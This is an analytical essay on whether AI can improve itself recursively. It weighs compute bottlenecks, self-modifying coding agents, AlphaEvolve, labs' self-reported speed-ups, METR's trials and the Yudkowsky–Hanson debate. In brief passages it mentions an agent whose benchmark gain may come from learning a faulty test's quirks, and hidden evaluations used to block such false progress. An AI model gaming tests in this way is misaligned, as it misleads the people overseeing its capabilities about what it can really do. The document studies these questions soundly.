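For a tenfold increase, the results for elasticities between 0.5 and 2.58 differ by less than a factor of three. They differ hugely for larger increases, which are the ones that matter if a laboratory can run thousands of copies of an AI researcher.

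However, coding is only part of research labour, so a programming lead doesn't multiply all of that labour by *s*. If *f* counts only people's working time, not the time experiments take to run, the two formulas can be combined. Coding 50 times as fast then raises effective labour to 1.6 or 4.6 times its original level. At an elasticity of 0.5, output rises only about 1.2 or 1.6 times.

AIs that do research also need chips to run on, and they would have to share those chips with the experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run its coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that share keeps growing and the total doesn't, adding AI labour will leave less computing power for experiments.

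### What the companies' spending reveals

The elasticity therefore decides whether a surplus of skill is worth much. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. A company that wants a certain amount of research as cheaply as possible will replace people with chips when wages rise relative to the price of computing. If it can do so easily, it will do so a lot. For the production function above, this gives

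ln(*K*/*L*) = σ ln(*w*/*r*) + a constant

where *w* is the wage and *r* the price of computing. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to computing, computing power per employee rises by σ percent. Whitfill and Wu collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training runs from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, so labour would be an excellent substitute for computing power and there would be no ceiling.

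An experiment on a small model may reveal little about the largest ones, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the company's biggest training run. Whitfill and Wu re-estimated the elasticity using the number of such experiments a company could run, which they measured by dividing its computing power for research by its computing power for training. The new estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

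The two estimates disagree because they use different prices for computing. Over the decade, the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing and a shrinking share on wages. One estimate uses the price of a unit of computing power, which fell a lot relative to wages. If computing was getting cheaper as its share of spending grew, the companies were using it to replace labour. The other estimate uses the price of one large experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so fast. By that measure, the companies spent a larger share on computing even as its price rose, so they probably couldn't do without it.

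Whitfill and Wu saw an argument for the lower estimate, but their data make it weaker than it sounds. The argument is that if raw computing power were the right unit, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, but it changed it completely. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Any error in their training figures therefore enters both sides of the equation. The assumption also makes the number of large experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs whose effect they wanted to measure.

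The ratio of one to three is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to experiments. The elasticity would be the same for any ratio that stayed constant over the years, but the companies may well have changed how they divide their chips.

The higher estimate isn't secure either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in all their checks, but 0.89 is below 1, which implies a ceiling, though a distant one of about 325 times present output with equal weights. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

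*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, concludes that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize. A laboratory could randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make this cheaper, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

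### Getting more from the same chips

Tom Davidson of Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks computing power will limit AI progress less than estimates from other industries suggest. Those estimates imply that unlimited research labour would speed up AI software progress between 2 and 100 times. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough note, Davidson rejects any limit below 10 times as implausible. He expects an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, which means the shortage of chips would hardly matter at first but could become a severe constraint later.

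His argument most relevant to a seed AI is that researchers need experiments, and a good programmer can reduce the computing power they need. If a new algorithm trains a model to the same ability with half the computing power, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Researchers can also abandon hopeless runs early and optimize the software that experiments use. Programming skill would then add to both inputs, and *K* would no longer be fixed in any useful sense, even if nobody bought more chips.

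The gains from better code may run out, though. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a kernel now uses half of a chip's capacity, no programmer can make it more than twice as efficient. Similarly, if two processes each use half of a system's computing power and AI can improve only one, then even cutting that one's use to zero would reduce the total only by half. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and least where checking takes many, as in designing a new architecture. Progress would then come in spurts that end when the parts AI can't improve use most of the resources.

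Experiments that need less computing power might not help with the largest models either. A company that doubles its efficiency usually trains a better model with the same chips, so an experiment close to that model's size still takes the same fraction of the company's computing power. Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips over the past ten years, making such experiments much scarcer, yet algorithms have kept improving. Progress should have slowed if large experiments were indispensable.

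That would be a strong argument if anyone could measure algorithmic progress separately from the growth of training runs. Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured progress came from a few old innovations that become more valuable as models get larger. Steady measured progress would then partly reflect larger training runs, and new ideas could have become rarer without anyone noticing.

Davidson also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while a laboratory staffed by AIs might increase it a thousandfold or more. Industries can also replace one input with another more easily over the long run, because they reorganize their work, and fast AIs might reorganize theirs in days or weeks. These are good reasons to distrust a low ceiling taken from other industries, but they don't show that the ceiling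 for AI is high.

### Can small experiments replace large ones?

If a result from a model a thousandth of the size holds for the full-sized model, a laboratory can run a thousand small experiments with the chips that one large experiment would need. Researchers already do this to some extent. Whitfill and Wu note that this practice changes nothing in their model unless AI becomes *better* than people at predicting large results from small ones. A fixed reduction in the computing power each experiment needs raises output once, but it doesn't make it easier to substitute labour for computing power.

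In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson reported contrary findings from his team at the University of Chicago. The team found, roughly, that the algorithmic improvements with the greatest effect on large models also need the most computing power to find and validate. Small experiments would then be most likely to miss the most important improvements.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues ran an experiment, described by Epoch AI, that shows how this can happen. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network. With a training budget of 10^15 arithmetic operations, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. With 30 times that budget, it was 26 times as efficient. If the trend continued up to the largest models of recent years, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient, but that extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

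This evidence is less discouraging for small experiments than it first appears, because a researcher wouldn't have needed an enormous computer to find out that the transformer was worth pursuing. Even the smallest test would have shown that it was better, and comparing the two budgets would have shown its advantage growing. Predicting how far the growth would continue would have taken judgment and luck.

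An algorithmic improvement that works mainly in large models does little for a seed AI whose computing power is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping altogether once they get too far ahead of the computing power available for training. They also offer a more hopeful explanation of why improvements work mainly in large models. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to ever larger training runs because they expected their computing power to keep growing, and might find different ones if it stopped.

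Some improvements don't need large experiments. Davidson argues that an AI blocked on one route to progress can take another, such as better data or better software around the model. Epoch AI notes that AI systems improved in the year before its article appeared without much growth in training runs, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. An AI that programs well could build many of the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning.

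Data could become scarce too, especially for skills that nobody can practise on a computer. Forethought replied that software progress means getting the same ability from less data as well as less computing power. A seed AI might therefore design an algorithm that learns from fewer examples, as people do. That would help a lot, but it is a very hard research problem that faster coding alone won't solve.

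### Is research judgment a separate skill?

The estimates from other industries concern more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at the company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that researchers think the quality of researchers matters a great deal.

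Good judgment is valuable partly because it saves computing power. Suppose an average researcher has to test 30 ideas to find one that works, and an excellent researcher has to test only five. With the same chips, the excellent researcher makes six times as many discoveries. If they wrote the code for each test faster, both would still have to wait for the results of just as many experiments.

A skilled programmer doesn't necessarily have this judgment. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, treats the "superhuman coder" and the "superhuman AI researcher" as separate milestones. A reader commenting on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, summarizes the scenario's argument and puts the gap between the two at perhaps five years if people had to cross it without AI's help. The superhuman coders would help, so the real gap might be much shorter.

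AI's judgment is improving as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the human half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time. Anthropic was testing its own models, and choosing the next step in a project may be easier than choosing which project to start. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that today's systems are incapable of research judgment.

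Studies of whole research projects are less favourable to AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts in one study rated AI's research ideas highly compared with those of human researchers, but that another study, in which AI attempted complete projects, found weaknesses in both its choice of ideas and its execution. An attractive proposal is easy to write, and reviewers can't know whether it will work until somebody runs the experiment.

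Judgment is also harder to train than programming, because a computer can't check it in seconds. A model has to wait for an experiment's result to learn whether the experiment was a good choice, and an experiment on large models may take thousands of chips for weeks. A model can learn some of this from published papers without running the experiments itself, but papers mostly report experiments that succeeded. A laboratory's private records of failed experiments may therefore be among the most useful things it could give a seed AI to read.

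## How much has AI programming improved AI so far?

AI systems now write much of the software their developers use, and some rewrite their own. How much this improves AI depends on which part they work on. They can improve the program around a language model, which gives the model its instructions and tools and controls what happens to its answers. They can also make training cheaper without making the resulting model better, or try to improve the model itself. The largest measured gains so far have come from improving the program around the model.

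### Coding agents that edit themselves

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a practical AI system because, for example, the value of a new tool depends on how the model uses it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025).

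The system started with one coding agent, a language model with a short Python program that let it run commands and edit files. The agent read the logs of its own attempts at coding problems, proposed a feature that might have helped, and wrote that feature into its program. If the new version could still edit code, it joined an archive. The system then picked another agent from the archive to modify, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. It produced 80 new agents this way. Keeping the weaker agents helped, since the best agent's ancestors include two that scored worse than their parents.

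An agent could rewrite any part of its own program, but the language model, the coding problems and the rules for choosing agents from the archive stayed fixed. Each new agent first tried 10 problems, and those that could still edit code tried 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, the most promising agents then tried more problems, for a total of 200. The best agent solved 50 percent of those 200, while the original solved 20 percent.

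The agents had learned sound, ordinary engineering practices, such as viewing a file a few lines at a time, replacing a single passage instead of the whole file, and making several attempts and letting a model choose the best. The resulting agent took about two weeks of computing to produce. It was about as good as the best open-source agent designed by hand, though worse than the best commercial ones. It also worked with other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19 percent of the problems with the original program and 59.5 percent with the evolved one.

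In a control run, the original agent made every change, so no improvement could help produce the next one, and progress tapered off early. This is evidence that the self-modifying agents had become better at modifying agents. But the loop had a built-in limit, because the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote every change.

The Darwin Gödel Machine had another fixed part, a procedure people had written specifically for coding, which turned each log into an instruction for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agents rewrite this procedure as well. On programming problems, the new system gained about as much as the old one. It did much better on other tasks, such as predicting which AI papers a conference had accepted, where its accuracy rose from zero to 71 percent. The first agent scored zero because it didn't answer in the required format, so that starting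 figure is misleading.

Zhang and colleagues then used procedures that had evolved on paper review and robotics to build agents for grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the original procedure had typically made no progress, and apparently hadn't even corrected the format of the answers. The evolved procedures produced agents with a median accuracy of 63 percent. These procedures had modified themselves to keep a memory of past attempts and a record of which changes had raised the scores.

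So the agents had become better at making improvements, as recursive self-improvement requires. But the effect didn't build up for long. After 200 rounds of self-modification, agents that inherited an evolved procedure reached 64 percent and those that started from scratch reached 61 percent, a difference that may well be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues write that they haven't yet established self-accelerating improvement.

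In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) got higher scores by giving the agents better evidence about their faults. An agent that studies a single failed attempt can't easily tell whether the cause was a weakness in its program or something peculiar to that problem. Each agent could also compare two of its own attempts at different problems, or its attempt at one problem with an unrelated agent's attempt at the same problem. The agents still couldn't change the language model.

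| System | Model that solved the problems | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Part of SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | o3-mini | Polyglot (several programming languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | o3-mini | Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.3% |

The starting scores matter as much as the gains. The Mendel Gödel Machine scored higher on Polyglot before modifying itself than the other two systems did after 80 rounds, presumably because it had a newer model. On SWE-bench Verified, two weeks of self-modification added 30 percentage points. A year later Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent, though memorized answers may account for part of that. Improving the program that runs a model can raise scores a lot when the original program is crude.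 But once the program uses most of the model's ability, further gains have to come from a better model.

Other systems from 2026 fit this pattern. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement by a Chinese technology outlet, describes an agent called ELITE that rewrote the program around its model and raised its score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0 to 85.6 percent. Many of the test's tasks are faulty, so part of the gain may come from learning the test's quirks. AIDE², also in the survey, worked alone for eight days and found seven improvements to itself. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), AIDE² keeps a change only after a hidden evaluation, which makes such false progress less likely.

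### Cheaper training and edited weights

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves algorithms instead of its own program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the process. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each attempt. Google's Gemini models then propose changes, the evaluator runs and ranks the results, and the best correct programs become material for the next round.

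AlphaEvolve can change only the block of code the user has marked. The evaluator stays fixed, so the system can't detect that it is optimizing for the wrong goal. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a paper that uses AlphaEvolve for mathematics, warns that the correctness of a result can't be separated from the choice of scoring function.

AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini, has improved the computing systems used to build AI. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that an algorithm the system found recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources by scheduling work better. The system also made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent. Work on such a kernel used to take experts weeks, but with AlphaEvolve they could get the result in days.

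The two percentages imply that the kernel took up only about 5 percent of the training time. The 1 percent saving is worth a lot of money to Google, but it doesn't make the finished model more intelligent or noticeably better at finding the next saving.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed larger successes. AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. In two days it found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google chose these examples and reported the figures itself. The doubling also suggests that Klarna's code had more room for improvement than Gemini's kernel.

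Work on changing a model's weights directly is at a much earlier stage. Huxiu describes an experiment called Self-Rewriting, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited its own weights in eight rounds and improved by 6.6 percentage points on unfamiliar mathematics problems. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on an image test from 7 to 70 percent. Smaller models got no benefit or damaged themselves. *HELIX* (2026) proposes a cycle in which the model and the program around it improve together. These projects are closer than the coding agents to what Yudkowsky meant by a seed AI, but the gains so far are small and come from experiments.

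### What the laboratories report about themselves

Companies that build the leading models have published much larger figures. All of these figures are self-reported, and the companies benefit if their models succeed and if progress seems fast.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

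Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

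In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings and may overrate work that resembles their own, though a constant bias wouldn't explain the rise.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how independently it works. Huxiu reports that AI writes over 75 percent of Google's production code, but that only 11.9 percent of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for approval) involve very little human interaction. AI can write all of the code for a change even when an engineer decides what to build, explains it, and rejects two attempts before accepting the third.

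OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. A system that needs this much help can still be very useful, but a laboratory couldn't leave it to improve itself overnight.

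In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's chart of its models' performance on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, newer models did better on public benchmarks without becoming much better at the company's own research. This is one person's reading of one chart, but these tasks matter more for self-improvement than most public tests because they come from the work an AI would have to take over.

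OpenAI rated a model "High" for self-improvement for the first time in November, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). The company's safety rules of April 2025 reserved that rating for a model that would help every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. That standard is high, but it assumes a human researcher for the model to assist. In October, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also complained that the laboratories publish no systematic figures on how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's ideas.

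### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the company's tests of the model, found no sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress. By then Claude had been writing most of the company's code for months.

Two months later METR published an assessment that seems to contradict this. According to the summary in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, had commissioned the report and removed the most useful evidence from the public version, saying it might help competitors. The estimate may still be right, but outsiders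 can't check the most important part of it.

The two findings can be reconciled. If a normal year's progress counts as 1 and Anthropic achieved 2, AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 1. With AI's help alone, progress would have been about 1.8 times as fast as before, or about 1.7 times if the effects of the different causes multiply rather than add. So even on METR's central estimate, AI had not quite doubled the pace. Popular summaries tend to omit this detail. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, writes that AI accounts for "almost all" of the acceleration, and Way Into AI writes that AI is roughly doubling Anthropic's pace.

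Linch rightly points out, however, that if such a figure is correct, research work must have sped up by more than overall progress did, since AI doesn't directly supply more chips or data. With the production function used earlier and a fixed number of chips, making progress 1.8 times as fast takes about three times as much research labour if the elasticity is 1, and ten times as much if it is 0.5. The threefold increase is not far from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff guessed.

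### What outsiders have measured

Guesses like that are unreliable, as METR found in a randomized trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers submitted 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, which at the time mostly meant Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed the reduction had been 20 percent. In fact, they took 19 percent longer with AI.

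The slowdown itself is out of date. These developers knew their projects extremely well, so they had less to gain from AI than most people, and the models were far weaker than those of late 2026. METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and reported its first results in February 2026. Developers from the original group took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, but the data for both groups were also compatible with no time saved.

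Worse, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR therefore thought the true gain was probably larger than measured. It couldn't determine how much larger, because the people who benefit most from AI are the hardest to enrol in a trial that sometimes forbids it. The result that has held up best is the gap between how much developers believed AI helped them and its measured effect, which is a reason to give less weight to any poll of a company's staff.

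MIT Sloan reported in September that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Taken at face value, these figures mean that developers put about twice as much coding activity into each release as before. Some of that extra work may have made the releases larger or safer, but if it had made the software much more useful, more people would presumably have downloaded it.

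AI research might be different, since its product is knowledge. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two projects for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The projects were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original researchers rejected both results. A second attempt at one of the projects, using GPT-5.6 Sol, ended in much the same way.

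Two projects are a small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their own question. Still, the agents could build and run experiments but couldn't produce a result that an expert would accept as an answer, and a computer can't check that part of the work.

The best case on the other side is Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, a group of agents based on Claude. They worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap after about a week of work. The agents closed 97 percent.

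The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another, so this is a research result that goes well beyond speeding up someone else's code. They worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or about $22 an hour. Two people working a normal week put in about 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as long, but a laboratory can buy 800 more agent hours far more easily than it can hire ten more teams.

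However, Anthropic acknowledges that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and that the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that companies sell. The agents were trying to raise a score, while those in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues had to satisfy an expert. That may explain much of the difference in results, although the problems and models also differed.

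Anthropic's evidence about research judgment needs a similar qualification. Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the human 64 percent of the time, but this was at 129 moments that Anthropic chose because the researcher was about to take a detour. At 127 other moments, where the human's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. Another Claude model judged both sets. A system like this could be valuable as a second opinion, but a laboratory that always followed its advice would discard many of its researchers' best decisions.

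### How can 52 times become less than two?

Claude's 52-fold result on the training code and a less than twofold gain in overall progress can both be accurate, because they measure different things. Several conditions would have to hold for them to differ this much.

The 52 means that a program ran 52 times as fast, not that Claude did 52 times as much research or worked 52 times as fast as a person. It also depends on how slow the program was to begin with. Anthropic warns against treating it as a real-world training speed-up, and considers the rise from 3 to 52 between models more informative. Experts have already spent years on the code that trains the largest models, so there is much less waste to remove. Even if AlphaEvolve had made Gemini's kernel 52 times as fast, training would have been only about 5 percent shorter.

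Even if AI could do some kinds of research work 52 times as fast as people, by the speed-up formula overall progress would not be twice as fast unless those kinds made up at least about 51 percent of the work. Their share could easily be smaller. Clark points out that many of an AI researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, take a few hours each and are within reach of today's systems. But few of them have a fixed goal, an exact measure of success and an answer within minutes, as Anthropic's test does.

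Some of the time people save must also go into work that adds little to progress. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 repairs that cut one type of error in Anthropic's software to a thousandth of its former rate. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But nobody would have spent four years on it, so Anthropic gained the value of the repairs, not four years of research. Anthropic's staff also produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. When work takes almost no effort, people take on jobs that weren't worth doing before, and their output rises faster than its value.

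Finally, somebody has to check the code. Suppose an engineer used to spend one day a week reading her colleagues' code. If the company now produces eight times as much, she would need eight days a week to read her share with the same care. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. Self-improving agents have the same problem even when no people are involved. Huxiu cites a study in which checking the changes accounted for between 75 and 94 percent of the cost of self-improvement.

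AI can also take over some of the checking, which would narrow the gap between the two numbers. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it goes into the company's software. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot. The engineers who wrote the code had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is a considerable help, but it would have missed the rest.

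## Once an AI matches its makers, does improvement speed up or slow down?

METR estimated that AI help had not quite doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress by late 2026. Whether such help will compound depends largely on the skill required for further improvement, *R*, which changes as the system improves. When an AI improves itself, its programming ability, *P*, rises, but it has used up one improvement, and the next may be harder to find. If *P* rises faster than *R*, an AI that has just matched its makers will pull away from them. If *R* rises faster, it will eventually exceed *P*, even if *P* starts far ahead.

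### Is the human level a natural limit?

Yudkowsky argued in his 2002 chapter that better designs than the human mind should exist, because evolution is a poor designer. It is good at small adjustments, but each one has to be useful as soon as it appears, so evolution hardly ever finds pairs of changes that would help together and do harm separately. Yudkowsky wrote that evolution also never "refactors", as programmers do when they reorganize a program's structure without changing what it does, usually to make later changes easier.

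His example was the genetic code. DNA specifies proteins in three-letter words called codons. The 64 codons stand for only 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and a stop signal. A designer could assign a spare codon to a new amino acid, making new kinds of protein possible. Evolution can't, because the change would disrupt proteins throughout the organism unless millions of other changes replaced the affected codons at the same moment, and evolution can't plan coordinated changes as human engineers routinely do.

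The mind should have the same weakness. Deliberate reasoning is its newest part, and modern humans have existed for only 50,000 to 100,000 years. Yudkowsky thought this was long enough for evolution to adjust quantities, but too short for it to build complex new machinery. The older parts of the mind evolved before there was any deliberate reasoning for them to support. He therefore expected the brain to have a huge number of fine adjustments but also some serious faults in its overall design.

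He also argued that AI is unlikely to stop at human level. We find human-level intelligence on Earth because ours was the first species intelligent enough to wonder about it, so finding it doesn't show that evolution had reached a limit. If minds in general have a limit, it would be "an astonishing coincidence" for it to lie exactly at the human level. For an AI to reach that level and stay there, every route to improvement would have to be blocked at the same point.

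This is a good argument against a natural limit at human level, since AI systems have already passed the best people at chess, Go and contest programming. It is weaker against a limit that comes from the AI's makers. The parity argument doesn't rule out that an AI no better at AI research than its makers would get stuck where they do. Language models are also tied to the human level because they learn much of what they know from text that people wrote. For either reason, if AI did stall near human level, it need not be a coincidence.

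We also don't know how long better designs would take to find. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argued from the fossil record that the search doesn't get drastically harder near human level, since evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Even if it is right, it is about how hard the search was for evolution, which tries small random changes, and an engineer may find different steps hard.

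### The ladder and the dominoes

An AI that improves itself first makes the improvements it can already see. These make it somewhat smarter, so it can see a few more. Yudkowsky asked whether the AI would find enough new improvements at each level of intelligence to reach the next. He compared the process to a row of dominoes, in which the spacing between the dominoes matters much more than the size of the first push.

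Suppose each unit of improvement in an AI leads to *k* further units. The first unit then leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total, including the first unit, is 1/(1 − *k*). An AI with a *k* of 0.5 ends up with two units of improvement for every one that somebody gives it, and an AI with a *k* of 0.9 ends up with ten. In both cases the gains shrink toward zero. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

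*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* borrows *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces in a pile of uranium. Yudkowsky sketched what the world might look like at different values of *k*. If *k* is well below 1, a linear gain in ability takes exponentially more effort, and a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Robin Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. If *k* is far above 1, a single AI improves so quickly that nobody else can keep up.

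### Hanson's reply

Hanson made his case in the email debate of September 1998, and *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998) quoted it at length and answered it point by point. Hanson observed that people have been improving themselves for a very long time, and that a six-year-old who calls someone smart for knowing and doing many things would find us vastly more intelligent than our ancestors of 100,000 years ago.

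Hanson argued from this history that smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement, but they try the easy, valuable ones first, so the remaining ones are harder. These two effects offset each other. He also argued that the whole world economy improves together, that big and easy gains are rare, and that most growth comes from many small ones. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long series of big, easy improvements when nothing else ever had.

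Yudkowsky answered that a seed AI's progress would differ in structure from this history, because a seed AI would improve the system that makes the improvements, and nothing in nature does. He also disagreed about the history itself. He thought evolution mostly consisted of long periods of stability and sudden leaps, such as the arrival of the Cro-Magnons, and that the history of AI consisted of a few big successes among many failures. He argued that if progress comes in jumps even without feedback, feedback should make the jumps sharper. He expected a seed AI to alternate between rapid breakthroughs and bottlenecks, with slow progress only when people intervened or added computing power.

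This difference in structure doesn't remove Hanson's difficulty about easy gains, because an AI that rewrites itself will also make the easy improvements first. Feedback raises *P* without lowering *R*. The coding agents that rewrote their own programs in 2025 and 2026 followed Hanson's pattern fairly closely, with large early gains on a crude program and much smaller ones later.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, or about 4 percent faster per step on average. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each 1 percent of speed-up took about 16 hours of skilled work. Contestants told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Six AI models made only small contributions when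 METR gave them a version that people had already optimized heavily and a budget of up to $10,000.

A contest with a fixed goal can't produce a breakthrough such as the transformer, so its results are bound to fit Hanson's picture of improvement in small steps. They also show that small steps can add up to a large gain. The size of the steps doesn't settle whether improvement accelerates, because even small steps would accelerate it if each one made the AI enough faster at finding the next.

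### Chalmers's premise and Thorstad's objections

Chalmers made this condition a premise in 2010. His "proportionality thesis" holds that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quotes his later wording of the thesis and treats it as the central question.

Suppose people build an AI 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that AI can build one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and the eighth generation is more than twice as intelligent as people. If each gain is instead half the previous one, the gains are 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, and no generation is more than about 21 percent more intelligent than people. Each generation in this second case is still smarter than the last, so proving that every AI can build a better one wouldn't prove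 Chalmers's conclusion.

Thorstad accused Chalmers of conflating intelligence with design ability. He also argued that good ideas become harder to find, citing economists' finding that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He added that a process can stall at its slowest part, that physical resources are limited, and that vast increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance.

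Chips provide strong evidence that improvements get harder to find, but AI progress could still speed up. Chip density kept doubling at a steady rate because the industry kept hiring more researchers. Those researchers had to come from outside, since a better chip doesn't itself design chips. If better AI software can do AI research, the research labour might grow fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty. Diminishing returns alone therefore can't refute Chalmers, because the outcome depends on how steep they are compared with the growth in research labour.

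### A model in which research gets harder

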